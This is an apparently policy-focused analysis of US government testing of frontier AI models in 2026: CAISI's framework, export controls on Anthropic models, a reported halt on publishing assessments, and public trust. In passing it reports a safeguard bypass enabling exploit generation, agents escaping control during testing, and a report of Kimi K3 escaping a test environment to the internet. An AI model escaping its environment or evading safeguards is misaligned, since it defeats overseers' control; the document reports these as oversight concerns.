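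Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. Transformer reports that CAISI is expected to play a "crucial" role, but outsiders can't check what that means without a public text.

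The framework excludes open models. This makes sense after release, when anyone can download and test them. But it is harder to justify before release, because a developer can't recall an open model once people have copied it, so a warning after release is worth much less. The EU makes no such exception for open models that pose systemic risks.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their public versions. This helps avoid the problem UK AISI had with GPT-5.5, when it could not test the final safeguards. But testing a nearly finished model leaves the developer less time to fix what the testers find.

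Later US measures are voluntary too. In October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for dealing with AI agents that escape control during training or testing. Companies can choose whether to tell CAISI about such incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The EU rules require developers of models with systemic risks to report serious incidents.

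### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his government used another law to take two frontier models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of use. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, for a limited group of trusted organisations. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards that let them look for software flaws and produce exploits. Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the government.

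On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and the company's own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

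It is still unclear whether the danger justified this response. Anthropic argued that most of its other models could find the same vulnerability. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) mentions a security researcher who had seen the work and considered it defensive research, not a jailbreak. He also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The government's letter is not public.

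A testing centre could have helped settle part of the dispute by giving Fable 5 and older models the same tasks, with and without Amazon's method, to see whether the method gave attackers anything new. CAISI had apparently just tested Fable 5, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. According to Transformer, this seems to have had little effect on the decision.

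The Commerce Department formally made that decision, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. According to Transformer, Politico's list of officials in the first discussions includes the National Cyber Director and several White House aides but nobody from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

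On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). By then Anthropic had added filters that blocked Amazon's method in most cases, though it admitted that they might also block a larger number of harmless requests.

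CAISI may have influenced the decision to lift the controls more than the decision to impose them. According to 9to5Google, its researchers called Fable's new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", which suggests that their opinion at least helped to justify lifting the controls. But it may only have supported a decision that Bessent and Wiles already wanted. CAISI has published no test results that would let others judge the safeguards.

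Lutnick wrote afterwards that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is surprising because an order issued four weeks earlier had disclaimed any mandatory preclearance. But the order limits only what its own section authorises, and the export-control rules already gave the department broad powers.

The episode also makes the agreements look less voluntary. Anthropic promised the government more early access to models that could affect national security and offered technical staff to work with government evaluators, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. CAISI could therefore gain from pressure that others applied. But access gained this way depends on the department's willingness to threaten companies, which could change with the next secretary or the next dispute.

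### What the senators asked

Five Democratic senators objected to the administration's handling of the case in a letter to six senior officials, dated 3 August and released the next day (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They accepted that the security concerns might be real but called the government's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They also noted that OpenAI had limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration.

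In the letter, the senators asked nine questions and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days. They wanted to know what standards and legal powers the government would use to restrict a model, which officials would decide, and what role CAISI would play. They asked whether outside experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how a company could see the evidence against it, respond and appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak or a fixable flaw from an ability that made a model too dangerous.

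The senators asked what legal authority officials had to request changes to a model while the company faced possible export controls, and how officials recorded such requests. If a tester's finding leads to informal, private pressure of this kind, outsiders cannot tell whether the demand matched the finding.

The senators also warned that sudden restrictions could drive customers to Chinese models. They wanted Congress to replace the improvised process with a statutory one. They did not ask about CAISI's halted publications, although published evaluations would have helped Congress judge the June decision.

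### How much influence does industry have?

A developer can make a tester's work harder without cancelling their agreement, by providing the model late, allowing only a few days for testing, or explaining little about how the safeguards work. Each of these can have an innocent cause, such as a rushed release, so a tester would struggle to prove that a company was punishing it for an unwelcome report. Testing staff who expect to need access to the developer's next model may also soften their criticism without anyone asking them to.

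Developers can increasingly point to other checks. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies that signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role remains for government testers if companies also set up their own evaluations or pay for outside ones. A company that has paid an auditor may feel less need to satisfy CAISI, which it can't choose or dismiss.

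The movement of staff also gives developers influence over these bodies. CAISI and UK AISI recruit from AI laboratories, which are also obvious future employers for people who are good at testing models. Even an honest evaluator may hesitate to embarrass a company where friends work or where they might later apply for a job.

OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The request may be public-spirited, and OpenAI would benefit from a competent tester whose findings customers trust. But OpenAI may also prefer a well-funded partner without legal powers to a regulator. The request doesn't show that CAISI favours OpenAI. It would be more worrying if CAISI's funding came to depend on companies' support, because a company could then withdraw that support after a bad report.

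The largest developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also helped to shape the review process by commenting on the framework before other companies had seen it. It was sensible to consult them because they know which security arrangements are practical. But smaller developers and independent researchers might have raised other objections, such as to the exclusion of open models or the vague definition of a covered model.

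The government also wants to use the models it tests. Executive Order 14409 directs officials to help agencies, hospitals and banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A presidential memorandum signed three days later directs officials to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. Regardless of what the developer says, an agency waiting for a new model has a reason to want the tests finished quickly.

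Despite these worries, testing would hardly be possible without industry's help. Only the developer can supply a closed model before release or switch off its safeguards. Its engineers can tell testers whether a low score is due to the model or a faulty test set-up. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, and some of that talent came from the laboratories. Budd credits CAISI's partnerships with the leading laboratories for making its experts a trusted resource. A hostile tester would probably get only the minimum help the agreement required, and might miss flaws that a cooperative one would find.

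This is a good argument for hiring people from the laboratories and for working with developers during a test. UK AISI's record supports it: the institute has published damaging findings about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and still gets access to new ones. But the argument doesn't justify letting a developer approve a report or keeping the terms of access secret. If CAISI's agreements already protect it from such interference, publishing the terms would do it little harm and would let outsiders confirm the protection.

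## What happened when the US body was told to stop publishing?

On 9 June 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. The article, which Hindustan Times reprinted, cites "people familiar with the matter", and no written order has come to light. CAISI kept testing models and published a report on a Chinese one on 17 July, so the halt was not complete.

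The instruction was one of several events that weakened the centre's control over its own work that year. Letters, official statements and web pages document some of these events, but the others are known only from anonymous sources.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | The White House removes Collin Burns four days after he became head | Many reports of the removal; unnamed officials for the motive |
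| 5–11 May | The Commerce Department announces three testing agreements, then deletes the announcement | Copies of the text and a news agency's check of the website; unnamed people for the White House's role |
| 9 June | News of the publication halt | Unnamed people |
| 26 June | Senator Ted Budd asks the White House to let CAISI publish | Signed letter |
| 17 July | CAISI publishes its GLM-5.2 report | The report |
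| 20 July | CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigns | Named Commerce Department spokesperson |
| 23 July | CAISI and UK AISI publish their Kimi K3 assessment | The assessment |
| 13 August | Representative Ro Khanna asks the Commerce Secretary to explain | Signed letter |
| 4 October | Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force | His public statement |
| 8 November | News that CAISI officials were asked to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |
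| November | The National Cyber Director's office refuses to release documents on the testing framework | Its letter to the group that requested them |

### Two earlier interventions

The White House had already intervened at CAISI twice before June. In April it removed Burns, who had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity for the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons.

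Giving up the equity removed the most obvious financial conflict of interest. The Journal reported that some officials thought the feud with Anthropic was the real reason for his removal. In August, Khanna was still asking the Commerce Department for the official reason.

The second intervention concerned CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which the Commerce Department announced on 5 May. Six days later, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that the link to the announcement led to an error message, and later to CAISI's home page. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to questions. The Journal's sources said in June that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished Executive Order 14409.

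Trump signed the order on 2 June, but the announcement was still missing from NIST's list of CAISI news two days later. The deletion hid little, because a commercial press-release service still carried NIST's full text. But if the Journal's sources are right, the White House was deciding what CAISI could put on its website a month before the reported halt. It gave much the same reason both times, that work on the executive order had to come first.

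### What officials reportedly ordered

According to the Journal, the halt applied to model assessments and would last while the government implemented the executive order, though the article gives no end date. The order had just set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and officials may reasonably have wanted to settle what was secret before CAISI published anything more.

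The Journal's sources also described a struggle over who would control testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security to play a bigger role in model evaluation, and the order was a victory for them. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say. Others complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power. David Sacks warned that overzealous testing, whoever ran it, could slow the release of new models.

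People on the losing side of such a struggle have an incentive to call the outcome a power grab, so the claims about motive deserve less trust than the claim that officials gave the instruction. A national-security memorandum that the White House published in the same week as the order does support the idea that CAISI was losing influence, because its section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI.

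CAISI probably did receive the instruction. The Journal had several sources and named a senior official. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston did not deny the story, saying instead that "the entire administration is working closely together" and praising Cairncross. Neither the White House nor CAISI immediately commented when Gizmodo followed up the story in *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd's and Khanna's letters both cite the Journal's article, so they are not independent confirmation. None of these accounts mentions whether anyone considered the Commerce Department's scientific integrity policy before giving the instruction.

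### How much did CAISI stop publishing?

CAISI has published at least four documents since the Journal's article, two of them about particular models, so AP's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | A Chinese model, with named American models for comparison |
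| 23 July, updated 12 August | Assessment of Kimi K3, with UK AISI | A Chinese model's cyber abilities, compared with leading American models |
| 16 October | Ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents, with the NSA and CISA | Guidance for organisations that train or test agents |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on measuring uplift | Test methods |

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* discusses the October guidance. The November draft deals with uplift, the extra help that a model gives someone attempting a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the draft until 22 February. CAISI can therefore still tell the public how to test a model and work with the NSA on a public document, but it rarely publishes the results of its own tests.

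The GLM-5.2 report was the first known model assessment after the halt. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives 8 July as the date CAISI completed the work and 17 July as the release date. The cover of the full report has the earlier date, but the text quotes Z.ai's market value "as of July 17", so somebody was still editing it on the day of release. Officials outside the centre may have reviewed the report during those nine days, or there may have been only ordinary checking.

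The halt isn't apparent from CAISI's publication dates. Its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 came out eleven weeks apart. The previous gap, between the reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro, was more than four months.

In early June 2026, the only stand-alone evaluations of American models on NIST's list dated from late 2024, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute. Such evaluations had therefore stopped about a year and a half before anyone reported an instruction to stop publishing.

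The halt still mattered. From June, a CAISI director would have had to persuade the White House before trying to publish an evaluation of an American model. The timing was also bad for the public, because CAISI had just made agreements with three more developers, and three days after the Journal's article the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Some results for American models still appeared after the halt, as comparisons in reports on Chinese models. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives Mythos Preview a score of 57% on ExploitBench, against 41% for GPT-5.5, 38% for Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2. Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview as too dangerous, but the government was evidently willing to publish its hacking score when the score showed how far behind a Chinese competitor was.

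The report also shows which of the Chinese developer's claims held up in an outside test. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test of its own. CAISI also noted where Z.ai had made no claim, as with cyber ability and safeguards.

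CAISI has not published a comparable check of an American developer's claims since the halt. The nearest equivalent is its researchers' reported praise for Fable's new safeguards, but no test results accompanied that praise.

It is unclear why the centre could publish the July reports. Officials may have lifted the halt, exempted Chinese models from it, or approved each report separately. The lack of reports on American models doesn't settle the question, because there were none just before the halt either. The White House finished the testing framework by 1 August, so a halt tied to the executive order might have been expected to end around then, but nobody announced that it had. In late November, NIST still listed evaluations of American systems among the centre's tasks, and the news item on the centre's home page was still the GLM-5.2 report. There is no known assessment of GLM-5.3, which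 Z.ai released in August.

### A vacancy and an informal chain of command

Fall resigned on 20 July, between the two reports on Chinese models. He had led the Energy Department's Office of Science and came to CAISI from a job advising the deputy commerce secretary. A department official indicated that his appointment had always been interim, according to Bennet, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had reportedly spent weeks assessing candidates for the permanent post. But the May announcement of the testing agreements called Fall simply "CAISI Director".

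In his letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna first wrote that Fall had resigned, then asked why the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. Both could be true if Fall resigned under pressure, but Khanna offered no evidence of that. The department's spokesperson confirmed a resignation, so "resigned" is the safer description.

Commerce officials expected to name a new director within weeks, but the centre still had no permanent one on 8 November, almost sixteen weeks later. Raman was running the centre alongside the rest of NIST, which left him less time to argue with the White House over a single report.

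Meanwhile Trump had created another centre of power, the Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on 4 October to coordinate the federal government's work on AI and keep America in the lead. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, it reports directly to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the War Department's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from NIST or the Commerce Department.

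Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told AP that the choice of Clayton and Michael showed that the administration was treating model safety as a national-security matter for the executive to decide in secret. He feared this would overshadow consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's place in the group is some evidence against this, since his agency protects consumers. Trump also said the force would deal with consumers and public interest groups, but he did not say it would publish anything about the models.

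AP reported on 8 November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Its headline, which states that staff "are reporting" there, goes further than the evidence. AP's two sources were former officials who knew about ongoing conversations. AP doesn't identify the office, which may or may not be part of the Super Intelligence Force.

An informal arrangement like this can make it harder for Congress to find out why a report has not appeared. CAISI is still formally part of NIST, so Congress would normally ask the Commerce Secretary. If a White House aide had asked for the delay by phone, the secretary might not know, and there might be no document to request. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. It said that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers and would ensure "continued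 U.S. leadership on SI".

### What Congress asked, and what it got back

On 26 June, Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". AP dates Congress's questions about the missing reports later, to August.

In a letter published by his office, Senator Budd praised the NSA's expertise and suggested that it and CAISI work together. He did not ask for full disclosure or object to the NSA's new role. He argued that public findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. This was probably an effective way to approach the Trump administration, because it presents publication as an advantage over China instead of a check on the White House. It also made the request easy to satisfy,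 since all the reports he cited were about Chinese models. CAISI published another such report three weeks later, but there is no evidence that his letter was the reason.

Only Senator Ted Budd signed the letter, although an early version of his office's press release, preserved by the archive Capitol Releases, described him as leading "a coalition of bipartisan Senators". The current version, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), mentions no coalition. Other senators may have dropped out, or a staff member may have made a mistake.

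Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August in a letter that Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP published. He asked for the specific reasons for the leadership changes, the deletion of the testing agreements and the block on model assessments. He also asked how the department would handle the risks of Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director. He wanted answers by 1 September, and one reason for the urgency was a report that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet in August.

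Khanna cited the Kimi K3 assessment to show why CAISI's work was important, and in the same letter complained that the government had blocked such assessments. Both points can be right if the halt was selective, but he didn't explore that possibility. Like Budd, he wrote mostly about China. Neither asked specifically for the results of CAISI's tests of American models, which the public lacks most.

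Neither letter appears to have received a public answer. The administration may have replied or briefed members privately, but that would not help the researchers and companies Budd had in mind.

### The dispute over the framework records

The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, and in September it reached an agreement with the government over documents about the voluntary testing framework. In November the government declined to produce key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came in a letter from Cairncross's office, the Office of the National Cyber Director.

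These documents concern the rules for testing, not the results for particular models, but they could reveal whether CAISI may publish its findings and who has to approve them. The law lets agencies withhold classified records, trade secrets and some internal advice. The government would have a weak argument for withholding the framework itself as classified, since a White House official had described it as unclassified, but related documents may well contain secret material or information from companies. If the group goes back to court, a judge can examine the withheld records in private and decide whether the government has to release them.

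Secrecy about the framework causes problems even for people who have no interest in CAISI's results. Axios noted that American allies and companies outside the process would have to guess how the administration planned to carry out its policy. A small developer has to decide whether to volunteer its model for review without knowing what the review involves. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* raised this problem on the day of the first briefing, when even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had reportedly not seen the details.

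### The case for secrecy

Some test results would help attackers choose a model, in hacking as well as biology. Suppose CAISI found that one model was much better than its competitors at using an ordinary employee's account to take over a whole company network, and that its safeguards rarely blocked such requests. If CAISI published this, a criminal group could start using the model while the developer was still working on a fix.

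Results can also reveal what the government knows. If a test relies on a software flaw that the maker has not yet fixed, describing the test in too much detail would reveal that the flaw exists. Even plain scores can reveal something when combined with other information. If outsiders knew CAISI's scores for ten models and which of those models the NSA had classed as covered frontier models, they could estimate the secret threshold, and a developer could then aim just below it.

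Publishing results could also expose company secrets. By May 2026 CAISI had tested unreleased state-of-the-art models, and published scores would have shown competitors and investors how good those products were. If developers expected every result to become public, they might stop giving CAISI early access, and the government would then know less about dangerous models than it does now.

Closeness to the White House could also be useful. A president's staff can act on a warning within hours, and they may take it more seriously if it comes from people they know and trust. They may also be more willing to hear bad news if it won't be published. But by November there was no public sign that CAISI had gained the extra prominence and money some people hoped the new arrangement would bring, though it was early to judge.

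### The case for publication

The case for secrecy is convincing for some details, but it doesn't justify withholding every result, as the government's own conduct shows. It published Mythos Preview's hacking scores in July. It also reported that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, never refused in ten exploit-development tasks. OpenAI or Anthropic can fix a closed model within days, but nobody can fix the copies of GLM-5.2 that people already have. If usefulness to attackers were the deciding factor, the GLM-5.2 result would be among the harder results to justify publishing.

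Attackers can test an open-weight model themselves, so CAISI told them little that they couldn't find out. This best justifies the difference in treatment when the American model is not yet on the market or is a version without safeguards. It doesn't explain CAISI's silence about a product that millions of people already use, because attackers can pay to test that too.

Stopping US publication also keeps less information from hostile governments than it seems to, because UK AISI publishes results for many of the same models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI has kept its access to new models, so publishing does not necessarily drive developers away, though they may tolerate criticism from a foreign institute more easily than from their own government.

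Published results also let other researchers find errors. Outside critics disputed CAISI's estimate of DeepSeek's lag in detail because they could see which benchmarks it was based on. The GLM-5.2 report notes that CAISI's scores on one software benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, tools and token limits. Readers who know this can allow for it, but officials who receive a classified summary may have nobody with them who would think to ask about such differences.

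Buyers need the results too. A hospital that wants an AI agent to read its email should know how often attackers can hijack the agent through a malicious message. CAISI can measure this, and compared several models in its GLM-5.2 report. Federal agencies may still get such information privately, since CAISI had agreed with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI. A hospital or a state government has no such agreement and would have to rely on the sellers.

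Congress depends on published findings even though it has access to classified briefings. Budd and Khanna both based their arguments on CAISI's public reports. A member who learns something in a classified briefing can't quote it in a letter, question a company about it at an open hearing or use it to explain to voters why a law is necessary. Toh told AP that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". The government needn't publish every test, but someone outside the administration has to be able to tell whether its decisions match the evidence.

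### What CAISI could publish safely

Much of what the public needs to know would be of little use to an attacker. The table shows one way CAISI could divide the information about a model already on sale.

| Information | Why the public needs it | Risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| That CAISI tested the model, and when | Shows whether any government check took place | Very low after release |
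| Which version it tested, and whether the safeguards were on | Shows whether the result applies to the product on sale | Very low after release |
| Which dangers it tested for, and how long it had | Shows what a good result leaves out | Low if the description is general |
| Whether the results supported the developer's claim | Lets readers judge the system card | Moderate while a flaw is still open |
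| Whether the developer made changes, and whether CAISI retested the model | Shows whether a repair is more than a promise | Low after the repair |
| Jailbreak methods, undisclosed software flaws, detailed biological results | Lets specialists check the work | High |

A notice containing the first five items could fit on half a page. In a hypothetical case, CAISI announces that it tested the release version of a model for nine days in May, covering cyberattacks and safeguards but not biology. It adds that the results did not support the developer's claim about its safeguards, and that the developer has since changed them but CAISI has not tested the new version. A bank deciding whether to use the model would learn that nobody in government had checked the changes, and an attacker would learn almost nothing.

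The verdict on the developer's claim is the most valuable item and the hardest to handle. It needs at least three possible answers, because testers often can't tell whether a model lacks an ability or they failed to bring it out. CAISI would also have to publish favourable and unfavourable verdicts on the same schedule. If it published favourable ones at once and held back unfavourable ones until the developer had fixed the flaw, attackers would soon learn that a missing verdict meant an unfixed flaw. Applying the same delay to every model would avoid this, though the developer's customers would have to wait a few weeks for favourable verdicts.

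Some flaws can't be fully repaired, so a rule of waiting for a fix before publishing would keep them secret forever. UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5 suggests an alternative. The institute published how long its experts had needed to break the safeguards, but not how they did it.

Unreleased models need more protection, since even revealing that a test took place can expose a company's plans. But once the developer announces the model, most of the commercial reason for secrecy is gone. CAISI could then add the model to a public list of its tests, without any scores. The list would show how many of the 40 or more evaluations CAISI had completed by May 2026 covered products people now use.

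## What happens to public trust when an official tester goes silent?

No known survey has asked Americans whether the halt on CAISI's model assessments changed their trust in the centre or in AI models. Pollsters have measured support for government testing, trust in AI companies and trust in federal information generally. Economists have worked out what people should conclude when someone who may hold bad news stays silent. The dismissal of the head of the US labour statistics agency in August 2025 offers a real case, with polls from before and after.

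### What the polls have measured

The closest poll question comes from Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). The polling company surveyed 1,690 US adults in June 2026, shortly after news of the halt and during the government's dispute with Anthropic over the safety of a model. It asked whose judgement of the model's safety they trusted more. Of the respondents, 30% chose the US government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

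Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports the government's two-to-one lead but leaves out the majority with no opinion. The government did lead among people who had a view, and its lead was larger among Republicans (38% to 9%). But "the government" could mean CAISI, the Commerce Secretary or the president, and a respondent might trust one but not the others.

Verasight also found that 89% of adults wanted companies to publish their safety-test results, and the same share wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before release. Both questions were about what companies should have to do, so the poll doesn't show how many people would object if the government kept its own results secret.

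Support is lower when pollsters include arguments against a proposal. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, just after the news of the halt (*AI Toplines*, 2026). AIPI described government testing before release and told respondents that supporters thought it would catch serious risks, while critics feared government influence over companies and slower development. In response, 59% supported the testing and 23% opposed it. When AIPI asked who should set safety standards and check that companies meet them, 62% preferred the government and 24% the companies.

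Americans also like the idea of testers outside both government and industry. Gallup reports majority support for independent expert testing. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, asked in a survey who should decide how such systems develop. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations were the top three answers, ahead of the companies.

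But people can want a government test and still distrust the government's account of it. Only 44% of US adults trust information from federal agencies at least a moderate amount, according to AP-NORC (2026), a research centre run by the Associated Press and the survey organisation NORC. The share with high trust fell from 18% in 2024 to 11% in 2026, the largest drop for any of the 15 information sources in USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026).

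Much of this trust depends on who is president. Republicans' mistrust of government information rose under Biden and fell after Trump returned, while Democrats' moved the other way, as Fortune (2026) reported from the same research. Trust in AI regulation is similarly split. In a March 2025 Pew survey cited by The Next Web (2026), 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. If people come to see CAISI as part of the White House, which party's supporters trust its findings may change with the president.

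### When silence should count as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a buyer should be suspicious of a seller who could prove a product is good but says nothing. The argument applies only if the seller can keep quiet but can't lie, for instance because a warranty or a laboratory certificate would expose the lie.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the idea with a laboratory game. One player, the sender, sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either shows it to the other player, the receiver, or stays silent. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more for a closer guess, while the sender earns more when the guess is higher.

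Suppose receivers learn nothing from silence and guess 3, the average. Senders with a 4 or 5 do better by showing their number. That leaves only 1, 2 and 3 among the silent, so receivers should lower their guess to 2. Now senders with a 3 should show it too, and the guess falls to 1.5. Senders with a 2 then do better by showing it, so silence can only mean a 1. Economists call this unravelling.

In the experiment, senders showed their good numbers and hid their bad ones. They expected receivers to treat silence leniently, and on average they were right. Many receivers overestimated the hidden numbers, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses. A VoxEU column on the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

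The public rarely gets such feedback about AI models. Someone who uses a chatbot for a year without trouble still won't learn whether it would have helped a stranger attack a hospital. So people are likely to be too relaxed about a missing report, even when they have good reason to think somebody is hiding a bad result.

Ronald Dye explained in 1985 why silence can be harmless even when the audience is perfectly rational. Investors may be unable to tell whether a company manager has any information to disclose, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and look like one with no news. Investors should still be a little suspicious of silence, but less so when they expect fewer managers to have news.

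Dye's condition fits CAISI well. Hindustan Times' reprint of the Journal's story revealed that the centre was still testing, but outsiders usually don't know which models it has tested. Officials' motives are also harder to infer than a seller's. Those who want to promote American AI have a reason to withhold a bad result, but an administration feuding with Anthropic might have welcomed one about Anthropic's model. If officials blocked every report for security reasons, outsiders can't infer anything about a particular model's results from the lack of a report.

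The developers may know the results too. A company with a favourable CAISI finding could publish it in its system card, if its agreement with the centre allows it. Grossman's and Milgrom's argument would then apply to the company, and a card with no CAISI result would be mild evidence of a bad one. But because the terms of the agreements are secret, a reader can't tell whether the company chose not to publish a result or wasn't allowed to.

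### Total silence, selective silence and altered findings

Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 new models are unsafe, and that a government test is right 90% of the time for safe and unsafe models alike. The tester would give a bad report on 180 of the unsafe models and wrongly clear the other 20. It would clear 720 of the 800 safe models and wrongly give the other 80 a bad report.

If the tester publishes everything honestly, 740 models get a clean report and 20 of those are unsafe. In the form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that a model with a clean report is unsafe is

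(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 2.7%.

The table gives the same calculation for other policies.

| What officials do | What the public sees | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every report | A clean report | 2.7% |
| Publish every report | A bad report | 69% |
| Block every report | Silence | 20% |
| Withhold only bad reports, and people know that a test took place | Silence | 69% |
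| Withhold only bad reports, and people know only that half of all models get a test | Silence | 30% |
| Rewrite half of the bad reports as clean | A clean report | 12.6% |

When officials block every result, people are no worse informed than if the tests had never happened. They can't tell the 740 models that passed from the 260 that failed, so a developer whose model passed gets no credit for it. But nobody is misled as long as people know that officials are withholding all the results.

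Selective silence misleads only people who don't know it happens. A careful reader who knows that a model was tested can treat a missing report as a bad one and reach the same 69%. If people know only that half of all models are tested, the figure for a model with no report falls to 30%, because untested models are mixed in with the failures. These figures illustrate Dye's argument. A public list of tested models would remove the confusion, but it would be unfair to a developer whose good result officials withheld for another reason, such as to keep a test method secret.

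Altered findings do more damage because a careful reader can't undo them. If half the bad reports are rewritten as clean, 110 of the 870 clean reports concern unsafe models. Someone who takes a clean report at face value will think the risk is 2.7% when it is 12.6%. Someone who knows about the rewriting can correct the average but still can't tell which reports are false. The rewriting also reduces trust in safe models, because their accurate reports look the same as the false ones.

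Even the suspicion that officials rewrite bad reports makes honest reports less valuable. A reader might think officials are equally likely to leave all reports alone or to rewrite half the bad ones. That reader should put the risk after a clean report at about 8%, three times the figure for a tester that nobody doubts. If officials rewrote every bad report, the figure would return to 20%, because a tester that clears every model provides no information.

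CAISI has been almost totally silent about American models. Its silence looks more selective across all models, since it published reports on two Chinese ones after the halt. A reader who knows this shouldn't take the absence of an American report as a sign of either safety or danger. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered CAISI's findings, although AP reports that critics of CAISI's new ties to the White House fear that findings could be "altered or muted" to please the industry.

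The real uncertainties are larger than those in the example. Nobody knows what share of frontier models is unsafe, and a model can be unsafe in more than one way. Weak elicitation also makes a tester more likely to clear a dangerous model than to condemn a harmless one.

### The dismissal of the labour statistics commissioner

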